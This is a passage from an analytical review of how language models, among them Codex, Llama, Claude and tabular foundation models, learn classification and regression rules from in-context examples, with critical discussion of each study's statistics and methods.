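| Smaller Codex models | 16 or 32 | Down to chance at about 16 |
| PaLM, all three sizes | 8 | Above chance, with little difference between sizes |

Each model's maximum prompt length limited the number of dimensions it could be tested on. No model did better than a support vector machine trained on the same kind of data. A linear support vector machine would have been a more natural comparison for this task, but the researchers used a polynomial one, which is cubic by default in their software. High dimensions remain difficult for language models. In 2026, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* found that predictive ability declined as dimension increased.

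Wei and colleagues inferred from PaLM's results that size alone doesn't produce the ability, and that Codex must have benefited from something else. But the smaller Codex models also performed above chance in low dimensions and fell to chance only at around 16. The PaLM tests stopped at 8 dimensions, below the range where the Codex models began to differ.

### What the sample size allows

Guessing on 100 queries could easily score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so chance could explain the smaller models' lead of at most 9 points. A lead of 19 points is too large to attribute to chance, since a guesser would score 69% or more only about once in 10,000 tests.

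The largest Codex model's score of 69%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 78%, is good evidence that it did better than guessing. The score is weaker evidence that it outperformed the smaller models. If the best smaller model scored 59%, it trailed by 10 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 7 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. Comparing the models query by query might have given a clearer result.

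### How little a score of 69% requires

Two idealised calculations show what simple methods could achieve. Both assume the threshold runs through the middle of the data, which the random pivot does not guarantee.

The first method multiplies each Bar point by +1 and each Foo point by −1, then uses the average as an estimate of the weights. If the 32 points come from a standard Gaussian distribution in 16 dimensions, the average has an expected component of √(2/π), or about 0.80, along the direction of the true weights. In each of the other 15 directions it contains only noise with variance 1/32, for a combined typical length of √(15/32), or about 0.68. The estimate therefore points about 41° away from the true weights. Two linear rules whose directions differ by an angle θ disagree on θ/180° of random queries, so the method scores about 77%.

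This method uses the labels to extract some information about the weights. It should still beat Codex, even though it makes only one pass over the examples and never checks whether its rule classifies them correctly.

In the second method, a model could add up the 16 coordinates and learn from the examples where to put the cutoff and which label goes with large totals, without estimating the weights. This could work because the procedure, as written, draws the weights from the same random-integer function as the points, so they are all positive. Larger coordinates therefore always push a point towards the same label.

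If the weights are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the cosine of the angle between them and a list of equal weights is close to their mean divided by their root mean square, or 0.5/√(1/3) = 0.87, which gives an angle of 30°. Adding up all 16 coordinates would thus disagree with the true rule on one query in six and score about 83%. By the same calculation, adding up any seven of them would score about 69%, the same as Codex.

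The prompt that the paper prints in full fits this account. The possible totals for 16 coordinates average 8,008. The rule "Bar if the total exceeds 8,008" gives the right label for 28 of the 32 examples and for the query, whose coordinates add up to 8,694. All 16 Foo examples have totals below the cutoff. The four errors are Bar examples with totals between 7,273 and 7,834.

The random pivot also makes it possible to score well without using the query. The examples are balanced, but the query can come from anywhere, so when the threshold is high or low, most possible queries fall on one side of it. A method that always guessed the more common side would be right 75% of the time. The examples give some information about which side that is, since points from the common side look like ordinary random points and those from the rare side have unusually high or low totals.

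Codex's 69% score shows that it got information from the labelled examples, because nothing else in the prompt indicated whether high totals meant Foo or Bar. None of the evidence shows that it added up coordinates or looked for unusual totals. It could also have reached 69% by estimating the weights poorly, by using similarity to the examples, or by some mixture of methods. Drawing the weights from both positive and negative numbers would make the test more informative, because a plain sum would then do little better than guessing, while averaging the signed examples would still score about 77% in the idealised case.

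## Decision boundaries drawn from thousands of queries

Several different classification methods could produce the same accuracy, such as Codex's 69%. When the inputs have only two coordinates, a researcher can learn more by querying the model at points across the plane and mapping the answers. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew such maps for seven language models in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. The maps were much more irregular than you would expect from the models' accuracy.

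### How to draw a map

The aim is to find a model's decision boundary, the line at which its answer changes from one label to the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a set of labelled points, half from each class, and write them into a prompt as examples.
2. Take the smallest upright rectangle that holds all the examples and lay a grid of 50 by 50 evenly spaced points over it.
3. Send the model 2,500 prompts, each with the same examples and a different grid point as the query.
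4. Colour each grid point by the model's answer.

Mapping three dimensions at the same resolution would take 125,000 prompts, and mapping the 16 dimensions of Wei and colleagues' test would take about 10²⁷. The method therefore suits only very simple inputs.

The researchers prompted each model to predict the label of a new pair of numbers and to answer only "Foo" or "Bar". Five models had public weights: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a version of Llama-2 cut down to 1.3 billion, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For these, the researchers compared the scores of the two label words. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, they used the word the model generated.

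The points came from three generators in scikit-learn, a widely used software library:

- Linear: each class is a cloud of normally distributed points, and a straight line runs between the clouds.
- Circle: one class forms a small circle inside a larger circle of the other class.
- Moon: the classes are two interleaving half circles.

No straight line separates the classes in the circle and moon tasks. The linear generator doesn't guarantee separation either, because normally distributed clouds of points have no edge. The centres in the test tasks could be as little as 2 to 2.8 apart, and at that distance even the best line would mislabel 8 to 16% of points if both clouds had a standard deviation of 1. scikit-learn also stretches each cloud at random, so the real overlap varies. Where clouds overlap, an uneven boundary may just follow the examples. But Zhao and colleagues describe the linear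 tasks in their maps as separable, so overlap does not explain the irregularities there.

### Fragmented maps and good scores

With 128 examples of a linear task, all the models in the comparison had fragmented decision boundaries, which differed a good deal from model to model. A small change in the coordinates could change the answer. A decision tree, a small neural network, kNN and a support vector machine all gave smoother boundaries on such a task.

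The models looked better when judged by accuracy, which tended to rise with the number of examples. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved about as much as a support vector machine and a neural network. Accuracy was measured on 100 held-out points per task and averaged over five random seeds.

Both results can hold partly because the test points come from the same clouds or curves as the examples, while the grid also covers empty corners. Suppose the data fill 40% of the rectangle, and a model is right on 95% of points there but guesses everywhere else. Its test accuracy is 95%, yet it mislabels about 32% of the rectangle.

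Accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are arranged. A straight boundary tilted 9° from the true one mislabels about 5% of points if the data are spread evenly in all directions. A model with a perfect boundary but wrong answers scattered over 5% of the plane has about the same accuracy. The tilted line fails only in two predictable wedges, and nearby points almost always get the same label, while scattered errors can occur anywhere, including deep inside a region where every example has the same label.

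A test set of 100 points can miss such errors. If a model mislabels a region that holds 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 test points falls inside it.

The maps could also help distinguish nearest neighbour from other methods. If a model copies the label of the closest example, every separate Foo region on its map must contain at least one Foo example, and a region without one must have another cause. Zhao and colleagues did not count such regions, so their maps are only suggestive on this point.

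### Order, precision and label words

Three changes that leave the examples' information intact nevertheless moved the boundary.

Llama-3-8B produced different maps when the researchers gave it the same 32 examples in five different orders. A support vector machine or kNN would have drawn the same boundary each time, because neither uses the order. Part of the shape of any single map therefore depends on which example happened to come last.

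Numerical precision also affected the decision boundaries. Researchers often save memory by rounding a model's weights, which is called quantization. A weight stored in 8 bits can take 256 values, and one stored in 4 bits only 16. When Zhao and colleagues moved Llama-2-7B from 8 to 4 bits, some areas around examples of one class switched to the other, mostly where the 8-bit model gave both labels a probability near 50%. If Foo leads by 0.1 in log-probability, it has 52.5% of the two labels' combined probability, and a shift of 0.2 towards Bar reverses the answer. If Foo leads by 2, it has 88%, and the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. A plot of the probabilities shows this difference, which a two-colour map hides.

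The researchers also swapped the labels Foo and Bar between the two classes. A model that treats the words as arbitrary should swap them in its answers too, leaving the predicted class of every point unchanged. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, however, the swap flipped predictions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to prior knowledge of what the labels mean, but Foo and Bar mean very little, and a simple bias towards one of the words would have the same effect.

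### Size, more examples and training on the examples

Larger models tended to be more accurate, and the 1.3-billion-parameter Llama was often the least accurate. But the larger models' boundaries were not reliably smoother, and even GPT-4o's map was fragmented. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because most of the models also differ in training data. Random sampling may also have contributed to the fragmentation in GPT-4o's map, since the interface chose each answer partly at random unless the temperature was 0. At a point where Foo has a probability of 70%, it would return another word three times in ten, which would make the map speckled even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly.

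Adding examples did not smooth the boundary either. Llama-2-7B's map remained fragmented as the number of examples grew from 8 to 256.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 128 examples, changing its weights so that it gave the right label for each, but the boundary stayed irregular. This training rewards correct labels at those 128 points, and a jagged boundary can label them all correctly.

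### Training on many small classification tasks

What did work was to train the model on the general problem of getting from examples to labels. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 tasks, each with an equal chance of being linear, circle or moon, and drew 256 labelled points for each. In every task the first m points served as examples, with m drawn at random between 8 and 128. The training then raised

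Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, and all earlier points with their labels), summed over i = m + 1 to 256,

where xᵢ is a point and yᵢ its label. Since m averages 68, the model practised on about 188 labels per task, or 188,000 in all. The labels were useful only in combination with the points before them, because the next task had a different boundary.

The test tasks came from the same generators, but with settings that made them harder:

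| Task | What the setting controls | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Separation of the clouds | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Circle | Inner radius as a share of the outer | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Moon | Noise added to the points | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

All four Llama models had smoother boundaries after this training. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers got smoother boundaries by training either the attention layers or the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. Training only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into scores for each token, worked less well. The embedding and output layers are the same size, so the number of trainable weights can't explain why training the embeddings worked better.

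A related experiment kept the body of the Llama model frozen and attached small new networks to it. A new input network, which received the coordinates as plain numbers instead of text, smoothed the boundary more than a new output network did. Both experiments suggest that some of the irregularity comes from how a language model represents numbers, before it compares the query with the examples.

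Most surprisingly, training Llama-3-8B on linear tasks alone smoothed its boundaries on circles and moons, and on tasks with three or four classes. Learning only to separate two groups with a straight line could not have produced this. The model may have learned something more general, such as that points with similar coordinates usually have the same label, but the maps can't confirm that.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks from about 3 million random generators, with 5 to 50 input variables, 2 to 10 classes and up to 1,024 examples. Each generator was a random network of variables in which every variable depended on others plus noise. Training directly on these tasks can fail because some are too hard to learn from the examples given, so they began with a warm-up that kept only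 the queries a random forest had labelled correctly.

The trained model's accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew from 8 to 1,024. On real datasets from finance, biology and other fields, it beat models such as GPT-5-mini by about 15% on average when there were many examples. Between 8 and 512 examples, its accuracy was on average within a relative 2% of a random forest's and clearly above that of kNN. It also scored 75.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, so it kept its general abilities after the training. Given Zhao and colleagues' maps, these gains in accuracy may not have come with smoother decision boundaries.

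Dong and colleagues also dealt with the effect of order by asking the model for each prediction several times, with the examples and input variables shuffled, and combining the answers in a vote weighted by the model's confidence.

### Adding examples where the model is unsure

Zhao and colleagues found a second remedy that leaves the weights alone. It uses the map itself to choose new examples. For each grid point, the researchers took p, Foo's share of the two labels' probability, and computed the entropy

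H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 0.5. They picked the points with the highest entropy, keeping them some distance apart, added them to the prompt with correct labels, and drew a new map. Between 32 and 256 examples, this gave smoother boundaries and higher test accuracy than adding random points. The remaining uncertainty lay along the boundary, where it belongs.

So the choice of examples made a difference, although their number had not. However, the method needs correct labels, and these came from a logistic regression that the researchers had trained to perfect accuracy on a larger dataset. They therefore already had a classifier that solved the task. In a real application, a person might have to label the points, and finding those points takes another round of queries across the grid.

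Some of the smoothing may also come from local corrections around the new examples. Going from 32 to 256 examples adds 224 of the 2,500 grid points, about 9%, to the prompt with their labels, all in places where the map was unclear. A model that only copied labels to nearby queries would also improve. Accuracy rose on held-out points too, so the new examples were useful beyond their own positions, but this doesn't show that the model had begun to fit a line.

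### Limits and later maps

Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, and they describe the maps as a means to qualitative understanding. They could also have counted the pairs of adjacent points that received different labels. A 50 by 50 grid has 4,900 adjacent pairs, and a straight boundary separates at most 100 of them, because it crosses each row and each column no more than once. The 125 isolated wrong points in the earlier example could add as many as 500 more. With this count, they could have compared models, example orders and numbers of examples directly, with error bars.

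The choice of models also limits the findings. All seven date from 2024 or earlier, and the five with public weights had at most 13 billion parameters and ran at 8-bit precision. Reducing precision from 8 to 4 bits moved the boundary, so reducing it from full precision to 8 bits might have moved it too. The prompts also followed a single template, apart from changes to the label words.

It is also unclear how much the maps reveal about ordinary language tasks. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), which tries to define decision boundaries for text generation in general, criticizes earlier work of this kind for covering only specially designed toy tasks. Zhao and colleagues did test six language datasets, including film reviews and news topics, and again found irregular boundaries in Llama-3-8B. But they first reduced each text to a point in two dimensions and gave the model only the coordinates.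 The classes may also overlap after this reduction, in which case a smooth boundary would be wrong.

*Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) also shows an irregular boundary, somewhat like that of nearest neighbour. The model was Phi-3, a small Microsoft model further trained on about 300 real tables. The paper suggests training on large amounts of synthetic data as a remedy, much as Zhao and colleagues had done. However, its system selected a new set of similar examples for every query, so two adjacent grid points could have different prompts. Some of the roughness may come from that selection and not from the model.

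*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* later tested newer models by measuring how often their decision maps agreed with those of classical methods, rather than comparing the maps by eye. The maps from both Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen3 model agreed most often with those of distance-based methods.

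## Claude on tables with more and more columns

The maps that showed Claude agreeing with distance-based methods come from a wider study by Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They tested five explanations for why language models do badly at a basic task in data analysis, learning from labelled rows in a table to label new ones. They ran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Four explanations failed, but Claude's accuracy did fall as columns were added, which supported the fifth, that it can't handle many columns.

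Each row of a table is one example and each column is one coordinate. Claude received three files in a single message (the training rows, their labels and the rows to label) and replied once, without tools. The columns had numbers instead of names. The researchers started with 17 well-known real datasets and two synthetic ones, and used 80% of each table's rows as examples and 20% as queries. They split each table in 25 different ways, which made 475 prompts.

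Claude was told to analyse the data before predicting, so it could reason in writing, but not for long. Each request had a limit of 60 seconds, which allows 6,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second. Applying a linear rule with 32 weights to 30 queries takes 960 multiplications, and writing them out would probably take more than 6,000 tokens. Claude seldom hit the time limit, since the 475 prompts took only 496 attempts. Its answers were evidently fairly short, so it must have done most of the computation internally rather than in written arithmetic.

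To compare tables of different difficulty, the researchers used a normalised score:

(accuracy − majority accuracy) / (best classical accuracy − majority accuracy)

The score is 0 for always guessing the most common class and 1 for matching the best classical method on the original table. Claude averaged 0.42 on the 11 tables that the researchers kept for the main analysis, with a raw accuracy of 64.3%.

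### The memorisation probe

Garnelo and Czarnecki first looked for tables that Claude had memorised. They left all the rows of one class out of the examples, then asked Claude to label those rows. A classical method scores zero on this test because it can only return labels it has seen. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris and breast cancer tables, and recovered many of them for wine and banknotes. The researchers took this as direct evidence of memorisation and dropped all four tables.

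Memorisation is plausible for iris, which GPT-4 could reproduce in full. But Claude could also have inferred the missing label if the probe used its standard instruction, which mentions a class 0 and a class 1 and says that labels are whole numbers starting from 0. When every example belongs to class 0 and the queries look different, 1 is the obvious answer. Classical methods easily separate the classes in all four tables, which fits this explanation, although the skin disease table is also easy to separate and passed the probe. Rescaling the columns, as the GPT-3 experimenter did with iris, would help settle the question, because the rows would no longer match memorised ones but would still look unlike the other class.

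The loophole matters because the breast cancer table has 30 columns. If Claude identified the hidden class by noticing that the rows looked unfamiliar, it can use a wide table at least sometimes, and the researchers removed evidence against their own conclusion.

They also dropped four tables on which no classical method beat majority guessing. That result is odd for one of the four, tic-tac-toe, because a fixed rule determines each label from the board.

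Other research supports the general worry about memorisation. In *The Illusion of Generalization*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model made for tables, on 165 datasets. Its median gain over always guessing the most common class was close to zero on tasks with two classes or several named categories, and many of its best results came from datasets that overlapped with its training data. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) compared a system of language-model agents with AutoML, software that selects and tunes classical methods automatically. The agents matched or beat AutoML on datasets before the training cutoff, but did much worse on later ones.

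### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a common explanation that language models need classes that barely overlap. They moved one class in five steps along the line between the two class centres, from fully overlapping centres to full separation. Each step raised logistic regression's normalised score by an average of 0.368 and Claude's by 0.089. With the classes fully separated, the classical methods succeeded, but Claude got only about 40% of the way from majority guessing to full accuracy.

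That result suggests a problem with combining columns. Suppose a table has 36 columns on the same scale, and a gap of 6 units separates the classes along a direction that uses all the columns equally. The classes then differ by only 6/√36 = 1 unit in each column. A method has to add up the evidence from all the columns to use the full gap, so looking at a few at a time isn't enough.

Another possibility is that Claude loses track of columns when a table arrives as lines of text. To test this, the researchers added the right answer as an extra column for both examples and queries, so Claude only had to find and copy it. It did this almost perfectly at most widths, even with 60 columns. This shows that Claude can locate and read a column, but the test did not compare different formats.

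Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, compared writing each row as a list of names and values with writing it as ordinary sentences, using 126 students' evaluations of two small GPT-4.1 models on 18 business datasets. The format made almost no difference (a median of 0.003 in error). Formatting can still hurt performance, as Liu and colleagues found when they renamed variables.

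Claude's score stayed about the same when all values were rounded to one, four or eight decimal places, so long decimals were not the problem either. The prompts in this test averaged 17,600 tokens, compared with 32,800 in the copying test on the same 11 tables, so shorter prompts didn't help.

Finally, Claude had to label many rows in one reply. The researchers split the queries into halves or quarters and sent each part separately, with the same examples:

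| Queries per prompt | Normalised score | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.422 | 64.3% |
| Half | 0.412 | 63.4% |
| A quarter | 0.407 | 63.1% |

A quarter of the rows was still roughly 8 to 35, so the test doesn't show what Claude would do with one query at a time. But if crowding were a serious problem, cutting the number of rows by a factor of four should have helped at least a little.

### Adding columns without adding a harder problem

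Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of columns within each table, because a table of 60 columns can be harder than a different table of four for many reasons besides width. They used random projection, which replaces the original columns with new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. They gave Claude and eight classical methods the same projected data at widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the original number of columns.

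| Method | Change in normalised score per added column | Correlation with number of columns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.009 | −0.21 |
| Eight classical methods | 0.000 to +0.012 | −0.01 to +0.32 |

With about 16 or more columns, Claude scored no better than majority guessing on most tables. A narrow projection discards information, and each added column restores some of it. The classical methods therefore stayed level or improved as columns were added, while Claude got worse.

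A correlation of −0.21 is weak, and a straight-line trend accounts for only about 4% of the variation in Claude's scores. Much of the rest comes from differences between tables, and scores already at the level of majority guessing have little room to fall. The researchers report that scores trended downward on every table, which is better evidence of a decline than the pooled correlation.

A second experiment held the information fixed. The researchers took 20 two-dimensional tasks, such as circles, spirals and checkerboards, and expanded them to as many as 64 columns. (These 20 and the 11 tables make up the "thirty-one datasets" in the paper's abstract.) Suppose the first three new columns are

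z₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂

z₂ = 0.9x₁ + 0.4x₂

z₃ = 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂

The point (3, 5) becomes (4.1, 4.7, 2.0). The third column adds no information, because z₃ always equals 0.6z₂ − 0.2z₁. The later columns add none either. A learner could use only the first two columns, which contain all the original information in a slanted and stretched form.

Claude's score dropped quickly as the number of columns grew, even though the problem never became harder, while every classical method stayed level or improved. This is the strongest result in the paper. The copying test had shown that Claude could pick out one useful column and ignore the others, but it apparently didn't discover that it could do something similar here.

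Akata and colleagues found no noticeable difference in error between functions of one input and functions of four. That is compatible with Claude's results, since a table with four columns is still narrow.

### A possible problem with the label file

In the main experiments, the labels were in a separate file from the rows, so to learn from the 87th row, Claude had to match it with the 87th line of the other file. Adding columns makes each row longer, which may also make this matching harder. The column test doesn't rule out this explanation, and neither does the copying test, because its answer was in the same row as the query.

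The rounding test counts somewhat against the idea, since it shortened the rows without helping. A simple check would be to put each label at the end of its row, as most of the other experiments with labelled numbers do.

Mixing may also have contributed to the fall on the real tables. In an original table, one informative column can be enough for a decent guess, but projection spreads its signal over all the new columns. Six of the 11 original tables have 22 or more columns. If Claude had scored 0 on all six, it would have needed to average 0.93 on the other five to reach its overall score of 0.42, almost matching the best classical method on each. Claude therefore probably did better than majority guessing on some wide tables before projection. But mixing can't explain the second experiment, where every new column combined the same two coordinates no matter how many columns there were.

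### What Claude's answers resemble

Garnelo and Czarnecki returned to the 20 two-dimensional tasks to find out how Claude classifies points when it does well. They showed it 60 labelled points and asked it to classify a grid of 400 others, repeated this with the grid in ten different orders, and took the majority answer for each point. They compared the resulting maps with those of 252 classical models, including many versions of the same basic methods.

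A Gaussian process, which weights the examples by closeness, matched Claude best, agreeing on 91.6% of the 8,000 grid points. Nearest neighbour, which uses only the closest example, agreed on 91.0%. The difference is 48 points, too few to tell which of the two Claude resembles more. Most disagreements lay near the boundaries between classes.

The matching Gaussian process assumes fairly rough functions, in which the output can change a lot over a short distance. Akata and colleagues found a similar tendency in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, whose numerical predictions fitted rough functions better than smooth ones. Part of that result is an artefact, because rough functions allow a wider range of predictions. After a correction, the predictions still fitted functions that vary over short distances better than those that vary over long ones.

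On the wider tables, the 30 classical models that agreed most with Claude each matched between 64.0% and 64.8% of its predictions. Nearest neighbour therefore can't explain why Claude got worse with more columns. If Claude had kept using that method, its score would have stayed as level as nearest neighbour's own.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether Claude was following a classical method but guessing more often as tables got wider. They replaced a growing share of each classical method's predictions with the majority class, choosing the share that best matched Claude. This raised agreement with Claude by at most 0.64 points.

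The test is less informative than it looks. If a model's own predictions agree with Claude's at a rate A, the majority class agrees at a rate M, and the share replaced is z, the expected agreement is

(1 − z)A + zM.

This is never higher than the larger of A and M, so the replacement can help only at widths where always predicting the majority class matches Claude better than the model does. If Claude guessed different labels at random, the correct underlying model would gain nothing.

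A more useful number would be how often Claude gives the same answer to the same prompt, since the researchers left its temperature at 1.0 and its answers could vary. If Claude guessed at random on half the rows of a two-class table, even a perfect model of its other answers would match it only 75% of the time. Without a measure of Claude's consistency, 64.8% could mean either that Claude uses an unfamiliar method or that it guesses much of the time on wide tables.

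### The rules Claude says it uses

For each two-dimensional task, the researchers gave Claude 160 labelled points and asked it for 40 predictions, an explanation in words and a formula for the rule. They then drew the boundary that the formula implied and compared it with the data.

| Predictions fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

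In the middle group, Claude predicted well but described a boundary that would have given different answers, so the rule it wrote down can't have produced its predictions. This may be partly because the requested format lists the predictions before the explanation. If Claude followed that order, it gave 40 labels before it wrote down any rule.

The predictions failed on half of these tasks, which is also surprising because two columns should have been easy. Some of the tasks, such as spirals, are difficult with any method. But this experiment again put the labels in a separate file, whereas the grid test put each label next to its point.

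Older models behaved differently on simple rules about text. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) includes a manual check of 200 rules that GPT-3 and GPT-4 models stated after seeing labelled examples. Each stated rule either was the intended one or contradicted the examples. The reviewers never found a model using a different rule and describing it correctly. Asking a model for its rule is therefore a poor way to discover an unexpected shortcut.

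### Why Codex beat chance in 16 dimensions

At first sight, Claude's results conflict with the Codex experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a much older model scored 69% on linear rules with 16 coordinates. The scoring can't account for the difference. If the best classical method had scored 90%, Codex's normalised score would be (69 − 50)/(90 − 50), or just under 0.5, while Claude was near 0 on most tables of that width. But the experiments differed in many other ways:

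| | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 | Decimals that mix the original columns |
| Examples | 32 | 120 to 552 |
| Position of labels | Beside each example | In a separate file |
| Queries per prompt | 1 | About 30 to 138 |
| Weights in the linear rule | All positive | Positive and negative |

The signs of the weights are probably the most important difference. A plain sum of the coordinates works well in the Codex test, but in Garnelo and Czarnecki's synthetic linear task the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so a high total gives little information about the label.

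The task is still learnable with its original 32 columns. After 120 examples, the averaging method from the discussion of Codex should produce weights about 32° away from the true ones, which gives an accuracy of about 82%. Claude failed as columns were added, so it did not do the equivalent of even this simple calculation.

The position of the labels could also explain part of the gap. Rounding and smaller batches didn't change Claude's results, so the type of number and the number of queries are less likely causes. Another possible cause is Claude's extensive training as an assistant, since instruction tuning often makes models worse at adjusting to new information in a prompt. Giving Claude the original Codex prompts, and then the same prompts with mixed signs, would separate most of these explanations.

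### One model, small tables and an interested company

The evidence that the number of columns has an effect comes from only one model, because the researchers ran only the two-dimensional maps on a second one, Qwen3-235B. The tables were also small, with between 150 and 690 rows in the main analysis. Small tables were partly unavoidable, since a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than Claude accepts.

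Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which builds models for tables, and she and Czarnecki wrote the company's white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*. The company benefits if general language models are bad at this work. The paper gives its prompt, settings and data generators in full, so anyone with access to a model can check the results. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the column test on a later model.

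Numbering the columns instead of naming them makes the experiment a better test of learning from examples, but a worse guide to practical use. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports that, in prompts without examples, the accuracy of four language models dropped substantially when feature names and task descriptions were removed. Çelik and Purucker, who work for Prior Labs, another company that sells tabular models, write in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?* that language models do well on tables with at most 64 labelled rows, because knowing what the columns mean then matters more than statistics.

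The closest test of newer models comes from Visa, though it did not test in-context learning because the prompts contained no labelled examples. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, payment records with hundreds of columns and asked them to identify a very rare class. Newer generations were generally better overall, but they caught none of the cases at the low false-alarm rate that Visa uses in practice.

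The same researchers then trained Llama 3.2, a language model with only 1 billion parameters, on billions of labelled records. It caught 38.3% of the cases, compared with 37.5% for Visa's own production model and 8.1% for the better of two standard tree methods. A language model can combine hundreds of columns written out as text if it is trained to. Dong and colleagues also succeeded with synthetic tables of up to 50 variables, which supports this conclusion. Claude's difficulty seems to come from what it was trained to do rather than from the text format or the general design of language models.

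### Models built for tables

Tabular foundation models do in-context learning on wide tables very well. The best known are TabPFN, TabICL and Google's TabFM. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* describes the task as in-context learning. Unlike Claude, these models take numbers directly instead of as text, and they are trained mainly to predict labels in synthetic tables.

*TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. TabArena gives methods Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. TabFM reached 1,785, and LightGBM, a leading tree method, reached 1,420 after tuning. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means TabFM should win about 89% of comparisons between the two.

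Purpose-built models usually ignore column names, which is the opposite of language models' weakness. They are also not always better than other methods. On Visa's data, four of them caught only 3.2% to 6.1% of the cases, even with 800,000 examples as context.

### Letting the model run code

A language model that can run code doesn't have to find the pattern itself. It can write a few lines that fit logistic regression to the table, and the number of columns then matters little. Fu and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash six hours per dataset to train any models it liked:

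| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,360 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,420 |
| Coding agent alone | 1,469 |
| TabFM alone | 1,785 |
| Coding agent preparing data for TabFM | 1,980 |

The agent beat both tuned tree methods but did much worse than TabFM. The agent and TabFM together did best because the agent could use the column names and task description, which TabFM ignores. Where these identified real quantities, the agents used formulas from physics or medicine to add new columns, which cut TabFM's error by 7 to 8%. On tables with generic or anonymous columns, the reduction was only 2 to 3%.

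Access to code helps less when the model doesn't recognise that it should fit a predictor. In *TopBench*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past cases and asked everyday questions that require a prediction, such as what a person's insurance bill is likely to be. With Python, GPT-5.2's score on single predictions rose from 0.55 to 0.60, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.65 to 0.66. Qwen3's fell from 0.57 to 0.43, because it often searched the table for an answer that wasn't there. A set of standard predictors scored 0.76 when given the target and the relevant details directly.

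The fitted program does the learning in these cases, so none of this is strictly in-context learning. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) tested a method between in-context learning and fitting a separate program. The system gives a language model up to 100 labelled rows and prompts it to write one rule as a short Python function. It then gives more weight to the rows that the rules so far get wrong, and prompts the model for another rule. With 1,200 training rows, the resulting classifiers had an error of 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional rule-learning program that also used 100 rows at a time.

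In preliminary tests, the model wrote slightly worse rules when it was shown 200 or 400 rows at once. Kumar and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to background knowledge, which it can't use when the columns have no names. Their method does avoid the mismatch between Claude's explanations and its answers, because the rules the model writes are used to make the predictions.

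## Transformers trained only on synthetic functions

Models built for tables learn well from examples because they are trained on little else. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) ran a very simple version of this training in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a transformer from scratch on millions of prompts made only of numbers, each based on a new random function. The resulting model has no language or web knowledge to draw on, so it can do well on a new function only by using the examples. Such models show what a transformer can learn to do in context, but they are only indirect evidence about Claude or GPT-3.

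### Linear functions with 20 weights

For each prompt, the researchers drew 20 weights and a series of inputs with 20 coordinates, all from a standard normal distribution. Each output was the weighted sum of an input's coordinates, with no threshold, so the task was regression, not classification. The model received the inputs and outputs in turn and predicted each output from the pairs before it. Training reduced the squared error of these predictions. It used 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 steps, which covered 32 million functions in total. The model had 9.5 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, except that it took each input as a list of numbers instead of text.

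The error is scaled so that always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, reaches an error of 0 after 20 examples, because the examples give 20 equations for the function's 20 weights. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorising training functions can't explain the model's low error. Picking the best match among the 32 million functions it saw in training would have given an error of about 0.2. A second model did nearly as well after training on only 10,000 different functions, the best of which would have given an error of about 0.5.

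Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways the model had never met:

| Change | Error, 20 examples | Error, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Each coordinate keeps one sign in all the examples | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| The query repeats an example | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Weights three times as large | | 0.028 |
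| Inputs three times as large | | 0.58 |
| Inputs a third as large | | 0.30 |

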